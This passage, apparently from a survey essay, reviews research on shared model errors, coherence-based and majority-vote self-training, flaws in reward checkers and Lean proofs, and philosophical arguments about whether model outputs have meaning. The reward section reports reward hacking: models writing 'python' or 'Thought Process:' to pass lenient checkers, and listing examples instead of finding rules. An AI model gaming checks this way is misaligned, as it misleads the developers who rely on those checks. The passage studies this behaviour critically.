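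Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. They tested 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters and adjusted the cutoff for "yes" to correct for a tendency to accept too many claims. On average, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. About 9.3 percentage points came from chance and 4.0 from correlation, so even independent errors would often have coincided.

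This is why choosing models from different families helped so little. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes of the models' activations, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the rate of false agreement was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another kind of probe it was slightly higher. A more accurate second model may therefore be better than a less accurate one from a different family.

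### How contradictions prove errors

Some errors can be proved without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

Now suppose both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent but just as wrong. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so their contradictory answers prove that they share an error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so checking for contradictions can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth.

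Without further assumptions, no method could detect those 4 errors from the same answers, because the models would have answered identically if the claim they accepted were true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers give only two limits on the rate of false agreement. This rate is at least the rate at which both models accept both claims, and at most the rate at which they accept at least one claim in common. If the two models in the example accept at least one claim in common in 90 of the 100 pairs, they could share anywhere from 6 to 90 errors.

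Contradictory answers prove an error only if exactly one of the two claims is true, so a badly written pair can make a correct model look wrong. Likewise, two different answers to the same question prove an error only if the question has a single right answer. A contradiction also does not show which claim is false, just as Potash's residuals did not show whether to trust the direct answer or the decomposition.

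The share of errors that contradictions reveal depends on how consistent the answers are. With the correction for accepting too many claims, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false agreements between models' answers, depending on the dataset. The range was 20% to 98% for probes trained on only one claim from each pair, and 5% to 77% for probes trained on both claims, which had learned to give the two claims opposite labels. Training a system to avoid contradictions can therefore hide its remaining errors from this check.

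## Training on self-agreement and training on outside checks

Developers can train a model to make its answers agree with each other. If agreement tends to accompany truth, this could make the model more accurate without anyone supplying correct answers. Developers can also reward answers that pass an outside check, such as a human rating, an answer key or a program that verifies proofs. After pretraining, either method can change what the model treats as true, but only training on outside checks can bring in facts the model has not already learned.

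### Internal coherence maximization

In internal coherence maximization, a pretrained model labels a set of claims as true or false and then trains on its own labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced the method for tasks that people cannot judge reliably. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

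where α is a weight that the researchers choose.

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from the others. The method hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and records the log probability the model gives the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the results.

A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a rule the researchers wrote. For factual and mathematical questions, the rule is that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

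Suppose the claims name Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia, and Paris and Lyon as the capital of France. With invented probabilities, three possible labellings compare as follows:

| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra and Paris | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| Sydney and Lyon | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 |
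| All four | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

The first two labellings are opposites but equally consistent. Contrast-consistent search needed correct answers to tell such pairs apart. Here the model has learned from its training text how people use the word "true", so it assigns lower probability to labels that reverse this use.

Labelling everything true gives the most predictable set of all, because a model that has just read "True" three times expects to read it again. The penalty for contradictions may be too small to prevent this. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, which gives the first labelling a score of about −21 and the third about −14, even though their formula counts each contradictory pair twice. They also found that maximising the score left many contradictions in practice, so their search repairs contradictions directly:

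1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the current labels. The search can return to a claim it has already labelled, which lets it correct early mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
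4. Keep the changes if the score has risen. If it has fallen by d, keep them with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search continues.

The search sometimes accepts a lower score, which helps it escape labellings that no single change would improve. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one task dropped only moderately.

### How the model's own labels compare with correct ones

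Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models judged answers to the misconception questions in TruthfulQA and solutions to school mathematics problems. They also chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a user's request, and judged which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives their accuracy after training on different labels, with contrast-consistent search for comparison.

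| Task | Model's own labels | Labels from outside | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) | 63.0% |
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) | 67.0% |
| Helpful and harmless replies | 68.0% | 65.5% (human ratings) | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) | not reported |

Without labels, the models scored only about 60% on misconceptions and about 50% on mathematics and replies. Most of the ability was therefore present after pretraining, but the models did not show it when simply asked.

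The result on misconceptions is the most surprising, since a method that favoured popular answers should do badly on them. It probably worked partly because people also write articles correcting well-known mistakes, and a model can learn from them which answers are considered wrong. The test questions might also have been in the model's training text. Wen and colleagues could not inspect that text, but they had changed the format of the questions, and the low initial scores make simple recall less likely.

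For helpful replies, Wen and colleagues took the majority opinion of four raters as the correct answer, so the 68.0% figure measures agreement with people's preferences.

Wen and colleagues tested whether other labels of equal accuracy would work as well as the model's own. They added random errors to correct labels until their accuracy matched that of the model's labels. The model's own labels still gave better results, and the researchers suspect that this is because they fit the model's understanding of the task.

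Logical consistency contributed less than the method's name suggests. Without the rule against contradictions, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on the reply comparisons the search nearly always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the main reason for the method's success. What they call coherence therefore depends mostly on the model's probabilities, and people wrote the logical rules.

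The method fails when the model has no way to know which standard is intended. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model's labels were no more accurate than guesses. Many sets of labels could be predictable and consistent, and nothing in the pretraining text gave the model a reason to choose the one based on the sun.

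In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues used a faster version of the method with the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model, which scores replies, on these labels and used its scores to train an assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained from Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The researchers suspect that the human labels were more accurate on those two subjects. Another reward model scored the assistants, so the comparison shows which assistant that model rated higher.

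### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of how a model can improve without new labels. They consider a complete set of answers, one for each question in a list, and define its coherence as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Here a₁ is the answer to the first question, a₂ the answer to the second, and so on. By the laws of probability, this sum is the logarithm of the joint likelihood, the probability the model gives to all the answers together. Internal coherence maximization uses a similar sum, in which each answer's probability depends on all the other answers instead of only the earlier ones. The order of the questions should make no difference, but for real language models this is only approximately true.

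In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses for burgers and for fries. For burgers, it gives mustard a probability of 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.3. For fries, it gives ketchup 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.3. But people who use mayonnaise for one always use it for the other, so mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has only 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers. A search for coherence can therefore overrule the answer that is most probable when the model considers each question separately.

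The most coherent answers are also those with the shortest description in a code built from the model's probabilities. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more probable messages, using about −log₂ P bits for a message with probability P. In the example, that is 1.74 bits for mayonnaise on both and 2.51 bits for mustard and ketchup. The length of the description depends on the model as well as the answers, so a falsehood repeated throughout the training text also gets a short description, much as Krestnikov's consistent false rules were about as easy to predict as the truth.

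Preferring short descriptions is a standard protection against fitting a few examples too closely. Suppose we have N questions with correct labels and choose the set of answers that best combines accuracy on those questions with a short description. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on all the questions is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N).

G is twice the number of bits the model needs to describe the correct answers, plus about 1.44. If the model needs 100 bits, the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 80% with 95% confidence from 10,000 labelled questions. If it needs 1,000 bits, the guarantee falls to about 37%. With only 400 labelled questions, the formula gives no guarantee in either case.

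In their main theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that when the correct answers come from a source with its own probabilities, the code whose probabilities are closest to the source's has the strongest guarantee in the worst cases. They conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice, because it is the best available approximation to the source of its data.

The paper acknowledges that its theorem maximises a lower limit on accuracy, so another method could do better in typical cases. It also acknowledges that the theorem assumes a very small δ, and that it has not compared its approach with rival methods in an experiment. The theorem concerns a search that uses labelled questions as well as coherence, and the paper offers only a conjecture about when coherence alone would do as well.

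The theorem still helps show where the supervision comes from. Correct answers have a short description only if pretraining made them probable together, which happened because the facts had influenced what people wrote. The search for coherence then combines this information across questions without adding facts. If the writers had been deceived, the search would have favoured Sydney.

The theorem's definition of accuracy has the same limitation. An answer counts as accurate if it matches one drawn from the source of the data. If the source usually names Sydney, a model that names Sydney is usually accurate in this sense.

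Qiu and colleagues respond to the objection that their method could settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They argue that the model gives such a theory a low coherence score from the start because it conflicts with much of the pretraining text. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the best set of beliefs. The reply is convincing for theories that few writers accept, but it does not protect against a mistake that the pretraining text supports.

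Their experiments are preliminary. In one, a small judge model with 0.6 billion parameters compared honest solutions to advanced mathematics problems with solutions that GPT-5 had made deliberately wrong but convincing. The judge assigned higher probability to the wrong solutions when it considered each solution alone, but the honest solutions fit together better when it considered solutions to related problems together. This is some evidence that checking agreement across questions can expose deception that is missed when each answer is judged alone, although it is unclear whether it would expose deception that nobody had requested.

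Another experiment used a one-billion-parameter model to search for coherent answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy began at 24.9% and averaged 45.9% in the best round of each search, but fell to 35.6% by the fortieth and last round. Meta, which developed the model, reports 44.4% accuracy on the same collection of problems, so the search may mainly have recovered an ability that the starting prompt did not bring out.

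### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority-vote training applies the same idea repeatedly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a model answers each question 32 times. Every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats with new questions.

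Shafayat and colleagues used self-agreement to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, on three collections of problems, then tested it on problems from other competitions. At first, it improved about as fast as a model trained with correct answers, and its accuracy roughly doubled at its best. When it was trained on the hardest collection, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers continued to help. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

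This behaviour earns the maximum reward because 32 identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model, which correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. The model had learned to answer 0 to other questions too.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why errors become entrenched. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If an update has its full effect, the new probability is

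p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 70% of the time and β is 1. Three full updates raise this to 86%, 95% and 98%. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula contains the popularity of the answer but nothing about Australia.

Rewards for confidence have a similar effect. He and colleagues trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for giving high probability to its own output. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it had favoured at the start, right or wrong. In the other three, training changed whether its favoured answer was correct.

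On larger collections of problems, every self-generated reward tested led to early gains and then a decline, though in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole output made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings, majority-vote training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided collapse, probably because it changed the model less.

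Sampling more answers does not correct a majority vote when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by sampling too few answers from errors caused by the model's tendency to give a wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. The majority vote is wrong about 75% of the time with 11 samples and about 98% of the time with 101.

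Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally identify a wrong but decisive majority without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of such majorities rises sharply with the difficulty of the questions. Developers can filter out uncertain votes, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

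### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority-vote training can still correct answers that the majority got wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would explain. Almost none of these problems had appeared in training, so the improvement must have come from votes on other problems.

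This is because one update combines the rewards from many questions. In the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answer at typical batch sizes. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless other wrong votes push the model in the same direction. Across 256 questions, equal pushes in the same direction add up to 256 times a single push, while unrelated ones typically add up to only 16 times.

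Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the rewards in a correct set. They compared the resulting update with the correct one on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced it to 0.29. At about 30%, the rule made the update point slightly against the correct direction, while random reversals still did no harm.

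Errors in majority votes behaved like the random reversals. Across five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the average update from correct answers. As with Lewis's witnesses, the result depends on whether the mistakes are scattered. All of these measurements concern mathematics. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail on widely held misconceptions, where many votes would be wrong in the same way.

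Training on correct answers worked better than majority-vote training even in mathematics. On a standard test of 500 problems, majority-vote training raised the share of correct majority answers from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. The two kinds of reward produced similar updates at each step, but small differences may have accumulated over the run.

### Gains from random rewards

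A reward can raise a model's accuracy without carrying information about the truth. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, discusses an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so most of the gain did not depend on which answers were right.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it also improved when the rewards went to wrong majority answers. The same treatment had little effect on a Llama model or made it worse. The paper attributes Qwen's improvement to test problems in its training data, and adds that an unfamiliar prompt format had probably lowered its initial score below its actual ability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise suggests that uninformative rewards lead the model to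 retrieve stored answers.

The effect also depends on the model being trained. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different stages, on the same outputs with the same random rewards. The results differed, and chance differences in which answers were rewarded cannot explain this.

Shafayat and colleagues used the same Qwen model, so part of their early gain may have had little to do with the votes. Wilson and colleagues provide better evidence that votes carry information, because they included a random reward as a control. Updates from the random reward had no consistent relation to the correct direction, whereas updates from majority votes matched it in both Qwen and Llama models.

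### Human ratings and answer keys

Human ratings bring in information from outside the model, but what they reward is approval. Developers usually ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

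If 70% of raters prefer an answer that names Sydney to one that names Canberra, the Sydney answer scores about 0.85 higher. If the raters knew the facts or looked them up, the Canberra answer would score higher.

Human approval can be a worse guide than the model's own judgement. In the blog experiment by Wen and colleagues, human judges identified the male author only about 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80% after training on its own labels. Both were scored against what the bloggers had reported about themselves, which didn't depend on the judges' opinions.

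Raters' mistakes are also unlikely to cancel out if the mistakes come from shared tastes. Wilson and colleagues found that a reward model trained on preferences pushed the updates away from the correct direction in a consistent way, though only slightly. They mention a known tendency of such models to favour confident answers. A developer who relied on one could therefore teach a model to sound sure on every subject, including those it often gets wrong.

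Training with an answer key rewards answers that match a stored one. This works well when the key is right and the comparison is sound, but Gupta and Joshi show that either can fail. A simple program may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". In one audit, four versions of commonly used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers when they were written in mathematically equivalent forms. In another, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Keys also contain mistakes, and one popular set of programming problems had errors in 11% of its reference solutions.

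Random mistakes mainly weaken the signal. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, and these errors are unrelated to anything else about the answer, the useful part of the reward shrinks to

1 − a − b

of its original size. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, for example, 70% of it remains. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions left a Qwen model with a final score of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. A Llama model, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

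A checker's mistakes are more dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them. In a simple arithmetic task, researchers made the checker accept any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Language models that act as judges have similar weaknesses. One judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and after a model was trained with this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

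A model can also match the answer key perfectly while reasoning poorly. In one logic test, models had to find a general rule that explained some examples, but the checker tested only whether the examples came out right. Some models learned to list the examples one by one and earned the reward without finding a rule. Kalai and colleagues argue that an answer key rewards guessing if it gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

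### What a proof checker guarantees

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. He and colleagues used a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination takes search, but checking a proposal takes only arithmetic. They had models judge their own proposals and rewarded the ones judged correct, which worked much better than rewarding confidence. The judgements became less accurate after about 200 steps, when the models seemed to exploit how leniently they judged, but accuracy later recovered. The judgements still come from the model's probabilities, so the method depends on the model being better at judging answers than at finding them.

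A proof checker removes that dependence. Lean, the best-known example, is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from Lean's axioms and rules. Lean rejects an invalid step even if a model gives it a probability of 0.99 or repeats it in a thousand samples. He et al. add that the checker remains equally reliable as models improve, unlike a reward based on the model's own answers.

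Checking proofs with Lean is an exception to the sceptic's third premise, that a consistency check depends only on the model's probabilities. The model's probabilities determine which proof it proposes, but Lean's rules determine whether the proof passes. A valid proof establishes that the theorem follows from the axioms, so training on Lean's results rewards entailment, whereas training on majority votes rewards only the most common answer.

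A checked proof may still prove the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi stress that Lean certifies the formal statement, and that someone must separately check that this statement matches the intended claim. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. This makes "Some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n" a theorem, though a reader who had ordinary subtraction in mind would consider it false. A statement can also be vacuously true. Lean accepts a proof that every even prime greater than 2 equals 7, because there are no such primes.

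Machine-checked work in Gupta and Joshi's 2026 survey shows that these flaws are common. An audit of five collections of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proofs. Some problems had statements so empty that a model could earn credit for proving nothing of interest, while others were impossible to prove as written. A mechanical proof can establish that a formal statement is empty or impossible to prove, but not what the author of the original problem meant, because the author's intent isn't part of the formula.

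Programs that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean make mistakes of the same kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translated a model's answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them. They report that 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Lean's rules are exact, so most of the remaining errors are probably in the translation.

The axioms also need support from elsewhere. A proof checker whose axioms were Peano arithmetic plus the false statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent would accept that statement without detecting a fault. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust Lean's axioms, but those reasons don't come from a successful check.

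The guarantee also covers only the proof that passed, not the model that wrote it. Rewarding valid proofs makes the model more likely to produce them and may improve its reasoning. But when the model later answers a question without submitting a proof, the answer still comes from its next-token probabilities, and nothing has verified it.

Most factual questions have no formal check. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" does not follow from the axioms of mathematics. Lean could derive it from premises about Australian law and the seat of government, but someone would first have to check those premises against the records.

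## Arguments about whether tracking truth gives a model's words meaning

Thermometers and weathervanes track something in the world without asserting anything. The height of the liquid in a thermometer is neither true nor false, unlike the sentence "It is 20 degrees in here."

A sentence needs truth conditions before it can be true or false. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has them because "Canberra" stands for a particular city, "Australia" for a particular country, and "is the capital of" for a relation between them. Suppose a model prints this sentence only when the facts support it, but its words stand for nothing. The printed string is then a good sign of the facts, as a thermometer reading is a good sign of the temperature, but the model has not stated a truth. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that this matters for checking facts.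 If "Peano" in a model's biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano refers to nobody, readers can judge only their own interpretations of the biography and cannot call its mistakes false.

Experts disagree about whether models' words have meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

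Many theories of how an internal state can be about something start from information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) gives Fred Dretske's definition, on which a state carries the information that p if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of p given that state is 1. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is a fire. But on this definition smoke cannot carry that information when there is no fire, so information alone does not explain how anything can be false. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) treats the possibility of error as essential to representation. A broken thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a 25-degree room is wrong only because people made it to show the temperature. Theories of meaning disagree about what could provide a similar standard of correctness for a language model.

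### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, look for the standard in a speaker's intentions. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if its producer has the right kinds of intentions.
2. Language models cannot have such intentions.

Conclusion: the outputs of language models have no meaning.

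Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with examples of ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, because she meant the animal. If so, her intention helps determine what her words mean, even though her listeners' interpretation would make her sentence true.

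They then extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and a given string could belong to infinitely many languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but can be about the trunk of a car in Britain, so the speaker must somehow settle on one set of conventions. The speaker can do this without conscious planning. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and it is enough that the animal concept led her to say "bat".

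The idea of a convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis. He treated a language as a pairing of sentences with truth conditions, and asked what makes one pairing the language of a particular population. His answer was a convention of truthfulness and trust. People regularly try to say only what is true in that language, and they expect others to do the same, because everyone has an interest in communicating.

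Truthfulness requires consistency, but consistency does not determine which language people are speaking. Suppose a language is just like English except that "Canberra" names Sydney and "Sydney" names Canberra. Any set of sentences that is logically consistent in English is also consistent in this language, but "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is false in it. Australians' habit of saying true things shows that they are speaking English rather than the swapped language. But truthfulness does not determine what the names refer to. If we also reinterpret every predicate to undo the swap, so that "is the capital of Australia" applies to Sydney, every sentence keeps its original truth value even though the names refer to different cities.

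Pretraining does not teach a model Lewis's convention, because a model that matches its corpus repeats errors such as "Sydney" as often as the writers made them. Post-training can make the model's answers regularly true, and users come to rely on them. But Lewis explained conventions by what participants want and expect of one another, so regularly true answers would not be enough to make a model a participant unless it has something like wants and expectations.

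Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for their second premise:

- Splitting text into tokens discards information about which units have meaning.
- Each token has a single vector, so "bat" gets the same one whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment.
- Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so if a model has beliefs at all, they are about token statistics.
- The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing tells it that its data are linguistic.

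They add that a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas Sita might word her directions to New York University in many ways but would express the same proposition each time. They see the model's inconsistency as a symptom of the missing intentions. A model that always gave the same answer would still lack those intentions. They also do not make consistency a requirement for meaning, and someone who contradicts herself can mean both things she says.

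### The vector for "bat"

The claim that each word has one vector is true only at the start of processing. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a transformer first gives each token a fixed vector, then uses self-attention in every layer to update it with information from earlier tokens, so the resulting vector depends on the context.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, each vector has two entries, the first for words about animals and the second for words about sport. The vector for "bat" always starts at (1, 1). If self-attention adds half of an earlier word's vector, the vector for "bat" becomes (2, 1) after "cave", whose vector is (2, 0), and (1, 2) after "innings", whose vector is (0, 2). Clues after "bat" cannot change its vector, but they can change the vectors at later positions.

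The point about tokens is also weak. Baggio and Murphy note that OpenAI's tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", but letters have no meaning either, and readers still recover words from them. A model can likewise combine tokens in later layers. The description of training is incomplete because it leaves out the rewards for correct answers in post-training.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could give up the claim about vectors and keep their conclusion. Two different vectors for "bat" might reflect only that the word occurs in two kinds of context. Their argument would then depend on the claim that everything inside a model is about tokens.

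Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that bears on this claim. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Predicting tokens can therefore produce states that carry information about what the tokens describe. The result is less helpful for "Canberra", because a list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas no text determines in this way which city is Australia's capital. A sceptic can say that Othello-GPT represents only a complicated property of the list.

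The premise about intentions is also open to question. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* objects to requiring communicative intentions for all language. On Paul Grice's analysis, speakers intend to produce a belief in the listener, intend the listener to recognise this intention, and intend the recognition to help produce the belief. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" has no such elaborate plan. This is a good objection to Grice's analysis as a general requirement, but a weaker one to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, because the implicit intentions they describe demand much less of a speaker.

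Leighton proposes starting from what people do with a model's output. When a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, users can infer that Paris is in France and that Lyon is not the capital, and they can challenge or correct the answer. On this view, a model must be fairly consistent to take part in linguistic practice, because an answer that ruled nothing out would be useless to people. Consistency is not sufficient, because people must also take up the answers and correct them. Leighton sets aside the dispute over what grounds meaning, so the argument supports the claim that models participate in linguistic practice more than it supports the claim that their sentences have truth conditions.

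### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that a word's meaning depends mainly on what it refers to. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine is possible. They also understand "postage stamp" well enough to recognise stamps they have never imagined, such as one made of clear glass or one that exists only online. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. So the meaning of "postage stamp" comes largely from its conceptual role, which is its relations to concepts such as payment, letters and delivery.

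If this is right, we cannot determine whether a model's words have meaning from its training objective alone. We have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains clues to these relations because people used their concepts to write it, just as the Moon's movements contain clues to gravity because gravity caused them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly proposes that people's practice of referring to things has left traces in the relations between words, which training can turn into stable numerical relations.

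There is some evidence for such relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours and asked for the codes of others. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that the relations it had learned among colour words resemble the relations among colours.

Logical words are the easiest case for this theory. A symbol means "and" only if it combines with symbols for truth and falsehood in the right way. Someone who means conjunction by "and" is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each from "A and B". A model that routinely accepted "Canberra is the capital and Perth is in the west" but rejected "Canberra is the capital" would not mean conjunction by "and". Some logical consistency is therefore part of having the concept.

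Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the example of an AND gate, an electronic component with two inputs and one output. The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the same structure as the rules for "and". But 1 and 0 can stand for high and low voltage, on and off, or bright and dim, so a system can have this structure without representing anything.

The structure leaves a choice open even if we know that the two values are truth and falsehood:

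| Inputs | Output | If 1 is true and 0 is false | If 0 is true and 1 is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 1, 1 | 1 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The component computes "and" on the first reading and "or" on the second, where the output is true whenever at least one input is true. The same symmetry between truth and falsehood prevented contrast-consistent search from determining which end of its direction was "true".

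How much the AND gate shows depends on whether a model's outputs have propositional content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only when it joins things with such content, and they rely on their earlier argument that a model's outputs have none. Anyone who rejects that argument can accept everything they say about the gate and still hold that a model's "and" expresses conjunction. "And" also has a much richer role in a language model than in a circuit, because it interacts with "not", "or", "because" and "true". These connections rule out many rival readings, including the one that reads "and" as "or" while keeping the meanings of the other words fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it plausible that the right relations are enough to give logical words meaning.

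They do not think so for words like "Canberra". Indefinitely many possible networks of representations fit together, and something outside the network has to select the one that fits our world. This is Russell's objection to the coherence theory of truth, applied to meaning. Piantadosi and Hill leave room for an answer because they count reference as an optional aspect of a conceptual role, relevant to some concepts and not to others, though it is clearly relevant to the name of a city. Their theory makes the right inferential relations necessary for meaning and perhaps sufficient for some words. Self-agreement does not supply those relations, because giving the same answer in 50 samples does not connect one concept with another.

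### Reference through a linguistic community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) look for the connection between words and the world in the history of words. Suppose ants leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this.

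Luke's beliefs do not explain this difference, because he has read only one sentence about Peano, and his one substantive belief about him is true of Gödel instead. His word still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. This explanation of reference is externalist because it relies on facts outside the speaker's mind.

Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth supports the same conclusion. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has the chemical composition XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both draw the same inferences with the word "water", but they refer to different liquids. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that inferences do not fix reference, though they allow that reference may require some ability to draw inferences.

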